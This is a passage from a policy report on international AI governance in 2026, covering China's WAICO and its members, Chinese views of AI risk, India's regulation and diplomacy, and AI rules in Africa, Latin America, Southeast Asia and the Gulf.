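At the same session, the legislature ratified the agreement on WAICO. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), the organisation aims to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's summary of the agreement. Any state can join, and the Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

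In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, the Xinhua reporters Sun and Zhou (2026) describe three priorities for WAICO. The first is capacity-building through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is matching countries that need AI products with those that can supply them, and the third is supporting the UN's work. Sun and Zhou add that membership does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and places no "unnecessary" limits on its AI development.

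That assurance helps explain how Kazakhstan could join both WAICO and the US-led Pax Silica. It also suggests that WAICO will do little to restrain developers. SESEC's summary of its powers includes none to inspect a laboratory, block a model or punish a member.

Its influence is more likely to come through technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body to which Russia belongs, lists harmonising standards and making systems work together among WAICO's main functions. If members adopt specifications that Chinese companies already meet, those companies gain an advantage even though no member gives up a formal power. SESEC does not say whether it expects WAICO to lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

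Eight more countries joined the original 29 two weeks after the July ceremony. SESEC's list gives the 37 as follows:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
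| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

China's Foreign Ministry has since counted a 38th founding member, which Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) does not name.

No G7 country or European Union member is on the list. India is the only member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that China helped to found, that has not joined. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have more money for AI than most of the countries that signed, are also absent. So is Thailand, although its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference.

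SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's population and territory. The population share looks too high, because national figures add up to about 40% of the world's people. China alone accounts for more than two fifths of the members' combined population.

### Is WAICO mostly symbolic?

Speakers at the expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They said it had few high-level signatories, no Western participants and few African ones.

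The list of members contradicts the claim about Africa, at least for WAICO. Ten of the 29 original signatories were African, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* gives the same count. These ten, more than a third of the total, had already signed when the experts met on 23 July. Three more African states signed later, bringing the total to about a quarter of the continent's 54 states. Most African states, including Nigeria and Egypt, have not signed, but only six African countries belonged to any of the seven initiatives in the UN Advisory Body's 2024 count.

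The criticism about rank is partly right. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister to the July ceremony. Of the eight later signatories, only Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats posted to China signed for the rest, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). An ambassador's signature commits a state as much as a minister's does, but the signer's rank probably reflects how important the government considers the event.

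Whether WAICO has anything to offer matters more. Caixin Global reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, cooperation centres with blocs such as the African Union and ASEAN, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training works out at 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight per country if spread evenly over the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main UN bloc of developing countries. That could help a small ministry that has nobody trained in AI, but it would not build an AI industry.

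China made these pledges, not WAICO, so they do not show that the organisation has its own budget. Before the agreement was public, Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five on whether it had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. It would score higher now, since the agreement covers its structure, decision-making and membership, but it is still unclear who pays for it.

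Governments may find joining WAICO worthwhile even if the benefits are small. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that the Ethiopian government presented its membership as a sign of its commitment to AI and international cooperation. If signing requires little of a government and leaves it free to work with Washington as well, a modest chance of training or cheaper technology is enough.

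China's choice of a separate body is also in some tension with its claim that the UN should be the main channel. WAICO operates outside the UN system, has its headquarters in Shanghai and admits states on terms that China proposed. Beijing responds that WAICO follows the UN Charter and will help carry out UN agreements, and Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. WAICO is compatible with the UN as the main channel as long as its work is limited to training and technical cooperation, but the two would be harder to reconcile if WAICO began writing rules or standards that competed with the UN's.

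### Differences within China

Chinese discussions of AI risk are easy to misread because one word, *ānquán*, means both "safety" and "security", a problem that Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* discusses. An official who promises AI *ānquán* may mean political stability, protection from hackers or a model that behaves as its developers intended. The podcast also describes how the concerns of China's safety community have shifted from bias and deepfakes towards weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

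Some scientists close to the leadership have gone further than official policy. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that people could lose control of AI that recursively improves itself. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that, around the same time, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement in Shanghai calling for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design.

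Others who accept the danger do not consider it urgent. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It was therefore more concerned about misuse that was already possible than about a later loss of control.

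The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state think tanks, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This gives foreign researchers a recognised group to talk to. However, the association was created mainly to represent China in international discussions, and it lacks the large central testing staff of the British institute.

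Concordia AI works from outside the government. It runs its own tests of frontier models and publishes less reassuring findings than a government promoting its AI abroad would choose to publicise. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

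Chinese companies have taken some safety steps of their own. Concordia AI's briefs from September and October 2026 mention a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and limits on the use of Kimi models for cyberattacks. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said commercial pressure led to the move to staged releases, so that move is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

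The ministries emphasise different things because they have different jobs. The Foreign Ministry presents WAICO as a source of practical help for the Global South, while the CAC writes about hazards. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, published AI success stories from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation. A foreign delegation could get quite different impressions of China's priorities depending on which officials it met.

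Even supporters of international governance disagree about when to regulate. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) quotes the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan calling for an international consensus and compatible national rules. At the same conference, Mongolia's former president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said that governance was not about "regulating at the very beginning". China needs the support of governments that share Enkhbayar's view, so it has a reason to keep WAICO's demands light.

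### Whether the concern about catastrophic risk is sincere

Sceptics can argue that China takes catastrophic risk less seriously than political content, because it makes companies pass tests on political content before launch but has mostly just published advice on catastrophic risks such as loss of control. DigiChina doubts that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by loss of control as the international AI safety community, which worries that a system could pursue goals its developers did not intend.

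China also benefits from sounding responsible. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, presents Xi's speech as part of a pitch to lead AI governance. Schaefer writes in *Trivium China Weekly Recap* that China's tighter regulation and willingness to slow model releases make sense as part of a decade-long contest over whose technology the developing world uses and who sets the rules.

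But a government can have a selfish reason to say something and still believe it. The Communist Party has long prioritized control of information and institutions, so it has its own reasons to fear software that nobody controls. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks also matches two of the three categories in Framework 3.0, where inherent risks include those that come from the AI itself. DigiChina takes the wording as a possible sign that he is concerned about flaws in model design.

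The lack of binding rules also does not prove that the Chinese government is unconcerned about losing control of AI. Researchers can test whether a chatbot refuses a political question, but they have no comparably reliable test for whether a model would escape human control. A government could therefore take the danger seriously and still not know what to require. The United States has not required licenses for frontier models either, and few people take this as evidence that no one in Washington is worried.

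MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Its memo collects favourable statements, so it shows that this message has lasted, but not how much it influences decisions. The warnings in Framework 3.0 are somewhat better evidence, because the document also advises Chinese companies on how to develop and run their systems. However, TC260 published it in English as well as Chinese, ten days before a planned summit between Xi and Donald Trump.

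Concern about AI risk seems real among Chinese scientists and at least some regulators, but economic development is a higher priority. There is much less evidence that the leadership would make large sacrifices to reduce catastrophic risk. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues disagreed about what would persuade Chinese policymakers to take the risk seriously. Some thought only evidence of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) would do so. Others thought recent American policy and new frontier models had already begun to change policymakers' minds.

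## India's position

India's government, like China's, puts development first, defends each state's right to choose its own AI policy and wants the UN to have a central role. The two governments differ in the partners they choose and in how they regulate AI at home. India has stayed out of WAICO and joined the US-led Pax Silica, and until October 2026 it held that it did not need a general law on AI.

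### Jaishankar's case at the UN

S. Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that each nation has the right to shape its own AI "eco-system" by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. According to webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026), he called AI a "transformational driver" of prosperity and promised to make it part of India's partnerships with the Global South. The danger he mentioned was misuse that worsens bias and weakens respect between nations.

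Jaishankar tied this to an older Indian demand. In Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026), he argues that lasting peace needs broad consultation that does not exclude "large sections of humanity". India has long wanted a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The argument that the old powers should share control of AI could be right, but it also helps India's claim to that seat.

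In June, India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni (2026), accepted in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* that risks deserve rigorous study, but did not want them to become the UN panel's "sole focus". He asked for equal attention to the ways developing countries could use AI in health care, schools and farming. Equal attention is an odd standard for a scientific body, though, because an unlikely but very severe danger may deserve more space than a modest benefit, or less, depending on the evidence.

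The reasoning behind "development first" is that most people will encounter AI in a clinic, a classroom or a welfare office. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that the urgent question for these people is whether the AI used there is reliable, safe and useful. The post presents India as a good guide because it has 22 official languages and runs digital identity and payment systems for a very large population. It concedes that these systems have raised privacy concerns and excluded some people who lack documents.

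Jaishankar did discuss one danger to international security. At a session on AI and shipping that he co-chaired with Greece's foreign minister, he said that AI could help attackers find weaknesses in vessels and undersea infrastructure. He added that more autonomy at sea would make it harder to tell who was responsible for an attack and leave less time for decisions (IANS, *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks*, 2026).

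India argues that each nation should decide for itself and that all nations should share in global decisions. These claims are compatible as long as the global decisions concern access to compute, data and training. A binding limit on frontier AI would make them harder to reconcile, because it would override some nation's right to build the model it wants. *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA* (2026), from India's Permanent Mission to the UN, lists national sovereignty among five AI principles and says India will argue for the "primacy of Member States". India would therefore probably put sovereignty first if it had to choose.

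### Regulation through existing law

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released the voluntary *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. The guidelines grew out of an advisory group's work in 2023 and a draft that received more than 2,500 submissions, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

The guidelines rest on seven principles, which Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines* lists:

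- trust
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

The third principle is the most informative, since most of the others appear in some form in almost every government's AI principles. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive rules for the time being and would strengthen existing laws instead.

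In December 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that the government pointed to the Information Technology Act, data-protection law and industry regulators.

India's reliance on existing law has some merit. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans already answers to the central bank, which knows more about lending than a new AI regulator would. But existing law mostly applies after someone has been harmed. That works tolerably for an unfair loan decision but badly for a catastrophe. Existing law also gives India little control over how a company in California or Hangzhou trains its models.

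Indian officials hope to fill part of the gap with a "techno-legal" approach that builds legal safeguards into the technology itself. One example is a hidden label on AI-generated images, like the one China requires. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, includes projects on deepfake detection, privacy, bias and risk assessment, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). However, hidden labels depend on the developer's cooperation, and someone who runs an open-weight model can often turn the labelling off.

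The guidelines assign the work to three bodies. An AI Governance Group and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee handle strategy, and the AI Safety Institute does safety research and technical validation. The government announced the institute in January 2025. It has a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a centre within the IndiaAI Mission coordinates research at universities and other partner organisations.

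India's institute resembles China's network of existing institutions more than Britain's institute, which has a large testing staff. This structure lets India use the expertise it already has in many places and languages, but makes it harder to assemble one team with the compute, security and company access needed to test an unreleased frontier model. The institute is also advisory and has no power to stop a release.

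Deepfakes are the main exception to this light touch, as the exam-coaching institute Vajiram & Ravi notes. In February 2026 the ministry amended its binding Information Technology Rules to require labels on AI-generated images, audio and video. The amendment also gives platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. A short deadline can stop a fake video before it spreads, but it gives platforms a reason to delete lawful posts without checking them. India has no equivalent of the security assessment that a Chinese company must complete before it launches a public chatbot.

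### The New Delhi summit and its declaration

India used its turn as host of the AI summit series to put its own priorities on the agenda. It organised the February 2026 summit around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven pillars (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The New Delhi Declaration, published on 21 February, has a section for each pillar, with at least one voluntary project or document attached to each (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

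| Pillar | What the declaration attaches to it |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared store of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
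| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons on adoption |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

The declaration imposes no obligations. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of a few pages, and the governments mostly "take note of" the projects, a diplomatic phrase that does not imply approval. The words "safety", "risk" and "rights" do not appear. The section on secure and trusted AI comes closest to these subjects, but it covers security, industry-led measures and policies that "enable innovation".

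That wording helped attract a long list of governments, including the United States and China. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, rejected centralised oversight in his speech at the summit, according to Fortune. He urged countries to build their "sovereign" AI on American technology. His government would be very unlikely to endorse a declaration that contained obligations.

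The projects could still be useful. A regulator with no testing staff could save months of work by using benchmarks from a shared repository, if someone pays to keep it up to date after the summit.

Reports of the number of endorsements differ because it kept growing, and because some of them count organisations as countries:

- **21 February 2026:** 88 endorsers. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, broke this down as 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).
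- **24 February:** 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).
- **End of May:** 92 on the foreign ministry's list, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

The South Centre's figure of 92 countries therefore seems to include the two organisations. If only 90 countries have endorsed the New Delhi text, they include at least 15, not 17, of the 118 states that the UN's Advisory Body found missing in 2024.

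### Two promises from companies

The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises from AI companies. Fortune reported that Indian AI companies and global frontier developers signed them, but did not name the signatories.

The companies first promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. Companies hold most of this information, and a labour ministry cannot easily collect it by survey. But each company decides what to publish, and figures from different companies may not be comparable.

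The other promise was to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South. This matters for safety because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language. But a company could keep the promise by testing only whether its model translates well, and neither promise commits it to delay or change a model that does badly.

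Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, told Fortune it was a good sign that there were any commitments. He hoped they would start a process leading to binding international agreements.

### India's choice of partners

India joined Pax Silica on the same day it hosted a meeting of the council of GPAI, the partnership linked to the OECD. Ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired the meeting, according to GPAI (2026). Fortune describes Pax Silica as an effort to counter China in AI, and treats India's entry as a sign of improving relations with Washington after a dispute over Russian oil.

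India's plans for its own models help explain the choice. At the summit, Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Several of the projects announced that week paired an Indian company with an American one. Larsen & Toubro planned what it called India's largest "AI factory" with Nvidia, and OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a data-centre business run by Tata Consultancy Services. To build models soon, India needs chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The US government can restrict their sale, so India's AI sovereignty depends partly on American policy.

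India did not sign the WAICO agreement in July 2026, as Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* notes. Before Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited China for a Shanghai Cooperation Organisation summit in 2025, however, Indian officials said they might endorse language welcoming the proposed body without committing India to join, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*.

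India's rivalry with China is a likely reason it has stayed out of WAICO, which offers help to the same developing countries India hopes to lead. In his UN speech, Jaishankar also complained that "non-market practices", a phrase governments usually use to criticise Chinese subsidies, undermine the Global South's right to industrialise.

*The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, criticises India's "self-imposed absence" from the alliances that China is building. The criticism has some force, because members will shape WAICO's standards and Indian companies may have to meet them when they sell to member countries. India could reduce this disadvantage by becoming an observer, which WAICO's agreement allows, but it would probably still have less say over the standards than members.

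India still works with China elsewhere. Both belong to BRICS, and Parvathaneni's June statement aligned India with the statement Uruguay had delivered for the "G77 and China". India is therefore better described as choosing its partners by purpose than as standing apart from the two powers. It turns to the United States and its allies for chips and investment, and to other developing countries, including China, for support at the UN.

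### Whether India speaks for other countries

The priorities paper calls India a "leading voice of the Global South" and a "bridge builder". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says India presents itself as a counterweight to the United States and China. These are India's descriptions of itself, and no group of states has authorized it to speak for them on AI.

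Endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration give some idea of India's reach. Most of India's South Asian neighbours endorsed it, including Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka. Pakistan did not, and neither did Nigeria, South Africa, Malaysia, Vietnam or Argentina. All 27 EU members endorsed it, but only 12 of Africa's 54 states did. WAICO, which asks for a signed agreement and not just an endorsement, has 13 African members.

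A government may be missing from the list only because it sent no delegation or had not finished its paperwork, so the list is a rough guide. It still suggests that India is no closer to speaking for Africa than China is. Many governments also decline to choose between India and China, since 19 of the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists had endorsed India's declaration.

Nor do the countries India wants to represent agree with each other. In Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, statements from the September 2026 session point in several directions:

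- Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI.
- Argentina promised not to regulate in advance.
- Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but feared that a slowdown would let a few countries control access.
- Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future to "paranoia".

India's call for national choice is vague enough that most of these governments could accept it. It is a good slogan for a coalition, but the members would split over what a rule should require, so it is a poor basis for negotiating one.

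India's claim to leadership is stronger where it can offer resources to other countries. The priorities paper cites a $150 million development fund with the UN and about 93 projects across 66 countries of the Global South, though these are not specifically about AI. In a separate statement on closing the AI divide, the Permanent Mission of India to the UN reports that India hosts nearly 300 open-source models and more than 2,000 datasets, and plans to train about 10 million people a year. If other countries can use the models and data, India will have a stronger claim to leadership than its speeches give it.

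EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 Vaishnaw urged countries whose AI ecosystems rank among the world's top three or four to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. That group would be even smaller than the G7. The proposal may be a sensible way to get standards for testing frontier models quickly, but it is hard to reconcile with Jaishankar's argument for broad consultation a month earlier.

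### Critics and the promised law

Some critics think India's emphasis on development neglects people's rights. The human-rights group Amnesty International said that AI in India contributes to "systems of mass surveillance" and called the summit largely irrelevant, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. The declaration does not mention rights, which supports this criticism. India's appeal to sovereignty makes the criticism harder to answer, because a state's right to deploy AI as it chooses does not by itself protect citizens from that state.

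Others think the government neglects catastrophic risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on such risks, told Fortune that people had informally discussed loss of control and dangers to national security with more urgency than ever. The official outcome included none of this. In India, the Hindustan Times opinion article *The door is open* (2026) urged the government in September to use legislation to shape AI safety at home and set an example for emerging economies.

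The Indian government used to say that existing law was enough and that poor countries should not treat AI mainly as a danger. In October 2026 it changed its position on existing law. Vaishnaw announced on 8 October that a consultation paper on regulation would appear within a month, with safety as its most important subject. The other topics include a human-first approach, skills, inclusion and limits on harm (Aryan 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*).

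On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said that the risks of AI now warranted a law. He did not explain what had changed since December 2025 or set out any duties for companies. Two weeks earlier he had said that industry should take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks and that legislation alone could not govern AI. The law might therefore be a firmer version of the 2025 guidelines, with more technical standards but no licences for frontier models.

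The ministry's consultation paper has not come out. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models. Until a law follows, the labelling and removal rules from February remain India's clearest binding rules written specifically for AI-generated content. India has no such rules for training or testing frontier models.

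## Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Nearly every government in these regions wants better access to AI and more influence over the rules governing it. They disagree about whether anyone should slow the leading developers and whether to regulate AI before or after it causes harm. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have binding AI laws, while the Gulf states mostly invest in AI and Argentina's president has promised not to regulate it in advance.

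### Positions at the UN in September 2026

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Bangladesh's foreign minister put the number at 128 delegations in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

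Barbados and Türkiye asked the most of the UN. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called for rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape", as Jahangir and Hendrix report. She was asking for every state to help draft the rules, which goes well beyond being invited or allowed to speak. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said a UN convention on AI was long overdue. A convention could meet Mottley's demand, since every state could join the negotiations. But it would bind only the states that ratified it, so it might do little about frontier AI.

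Two months later, Barbados and the UN co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Mottley said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). She also wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline.

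Nigeria was much less worried. After its remark about "paranoia", it compared AI to a knife, which an attacker can use to kill and a surgeon can use to save a life (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). Nigeria accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. The comparison doesn't cover the possibility that people lose control of an AI system, because a knife does nothing by itself.

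Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further by combining his promise not to regulate in advance with tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, according to Jahangir and Hendrix, who worked from a machine transcript of his speech. Milei aimed the speech partly at investors. Perfil's *Milei cuestionó los controles a la IA* (2026) connects it to a domestic investment scheme called the Súper RIGI and a bill on automated companies.

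Much depends on how Argentina drafts the liability rule. Opponents of regulating in advance usually argue that courts can deal with harm once it happens, but that works less well if the law also limits what a victim can recover. Milei is also unlikely to support Erdoğan's convention, since he harshly criticised the UN in the same speech, according to MDZ Online's *El discurso completo de Javier Milei en la Asamblea General* (2026).

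Pakistan took a middle position. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he wanted people to limit the speed and nature of future AI capabilities. He objected to leaving the decisions to "a handful of companies or capitals".

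Dar's condition allows some ways of slowing AI and rules out others. A cap on the largest training runs would bind only the few companies able to exceed it, and everyone else could keep catching up. Restrictions on chip sales would fall mainly on countries that are already behind. But inspectors probably could not enforce a cap without tracking advanced chips around the world, which Pakistan might also regard as gatekeeping.

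The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa linked AI to the minerals they mine. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, mentioned cobalt in connection with AI infrastructure and backed a proposed capacity-building fund. Congo's foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", Dunya News reports. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules and wanted the continent to process more of its own minerals.

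### What the rules require and who enforces them

The regulation behind these speeches ranges from advice to law.

| Model | Status | Main requirements | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union's Continental AI Strategy | Adopted in 2024, not binding | Governments should write national strategies and invest in skills, data and infrastructure | Nobody |
| Guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | Published in 2024, voluntary | Companies should assign responsibility for AI, choose a level of human oversight, monitor systems and inform users | Nobody |
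| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate only, as of July 2026 | Bans on some uses, impact assessments for high-risk systems, and rights to an explanation and human review | The data protection authority, together with industry regulators |
| Vietnam's AI law | In force since March 2026 | Risk classification, checks on high-risk systems, labels and incident reports | Ministry of Science and Technology |
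| Kazakhstan's AI law | In force since January 2026 | Bans on some uses, risk management and labels | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development |
| The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia | National strategies and ethics principles | Few duties specific to AI, though data protection law applies | In Saudi Arabia, the data and AI authority |

The African Union's strategy treats AI as part of Agenda 2063, the union's long-term development plan, and stresses education, health and farming. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, explains the reasoning: a government with few regulators and a small AI industry may do more harm than good by adopting expensive compliance rules early.

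The effect of the African Union's AI strategy depends on how each member state carries it out. Rwanda approved a national AI policy in 2023, the first in Africa, although the country has only about three data centres. Kenya published its strategy in March 2025, and Ghana published one in April 2026 that includes plans for a $250 million AI development centre. South Africa released a draft policy the same month but soon withdrew it because it contained fabricated, AI-generated citations. The draft proposed a regulator, an ombudsman, a safety research institute and an insurance fund, among other bodies. Cai and Guan doubt that South Africa has the money or staff to run them.

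ASEAN's members differ so much that they would struggle to agree on a common binding law. The consultancy Oxford Insights ranks Singapore 7th and Cambodia 118th among 195 governments for AI readiness. ASEAN's voluntary guide gives both countries a shared vocabulary. Singapore also offers AI Verify, a testing framework that turns some of the guide's principles into checks a company can run. But because the guide is voluntary, the companies that most need it are likely to ignore it.

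Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers classify their own systems and notify the science ministry of any they rate medium or high risk. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against technical and safety requirements, before anyone uses them. Because providers classify their own systems, the law depends on the ministry having enough technical staff to notice when a company has put a dangerous system in the wrong tier.

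Kazakhstan's AI law, signed in November 2025, focuses more on banning particular uses. It bans systems that manipulate people's behaviour, exploit their vulnerabilities or score them on social conduct, and it restricts the use of AI to read emotions. Owners must manage the risks of their AI systems, and users must be able to tell when content is synthetic. The ministry that enforces the law is also responsible for promoting AI, which gives it a reason to be lenient with companies it wants to attract.

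Under Brazil's AI bill, a person denied a loan or job by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the decision and request a human review. Companies could face fines of up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation, or 2% of their revenue in Brazil. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and the lower house received it in March 2025. Cai and Guan still described it as a bill in July 2026, so these rights and fines were not yet in force.

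The Gulf states rely on ownership more than legislation. The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017 and adopted a national strategy in 2019. In May 2025, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched HUMAIN, a company that covers data centres, cloud services, models and applications. A government that owns the data centre can write safety or security conditions into its contracts without passing a law. But the people affected by a system cannot enforce those contracts because they are not parties to them. The state is also investor, customer and regulator. Cai and Guan accordingly list transparency as a long-term weakness for Saudi Arabia.

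### Whether they copy Europe or China

A common objection to giving these countries more say is that they would add little because they copy their rules from the EU or China. There is some evidence for this. Kazakhstan's list of forbidden uses closely resembles that of the EU's AI Act. Vietnam's risk tiers and conformity assessments also follow the Act's design, and Cai and Guan report that Thailand is drafting a decree modelled on it. Costa Rica and Uruguay wrote their national strategies with technical help from bodies including the EU and UNESCO.

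ASEAN's AI guide is the best example of a region not following the EU's approach. European officials toured Asia in 2023 to encourage governments to adopt rules like theirs, but ASEAN chose voluntary guidance for businesses. The guide borrows heavily from a framework that Singapore, an ASEAN member, published in 2019. Brazil's bill has risk tiers like the EU's, but it would also make AI developers pay for copyrighted work they use in training, which the EU's AI Act does not. Argentina is not following either model.

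There is less evidence that these governments copy Chinese AI rules. None of the six models in the table has an equivalent of China's requirement that a chatbot pass a test on political content before launch. Chinese influence is easier to see in the technology that countries buy. Cambodia's AI market runs mainly on technology from Chinese and Japanese firms, and Cai and Guan point out that regulators have little freedom to set their own rules when suppliers determine technical standards and data flows.

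Copying a law can also be sensible, because it saves a small ministry years of drafting and helps local companies that sell to Europe. But some governments copy duties that they have nobody to enforce. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, for example, does little in a country with no one to act on the reports. According to Global Issues, which cites the World Bank, high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

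### The Fudan typology

Cai and Guan propose a more systematic way to describe the differences, rating countries on capability and orientation. Capability covers infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions. Orientation is what a government mainly wants from AI policy: development, compliance with safety rules, autonomy, or a voice through regional and UN bodies. They combine the two into four types of country.

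- Development-first countries have low to medium capability and treat AI mainly as a way to improve farming, health and schools. Most African states belong here, including Nigeria and Kenya.
- Rule-balancing countries have medium capability and prefer flexible regional guidelines. The examples are ASEAN members such as Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam.
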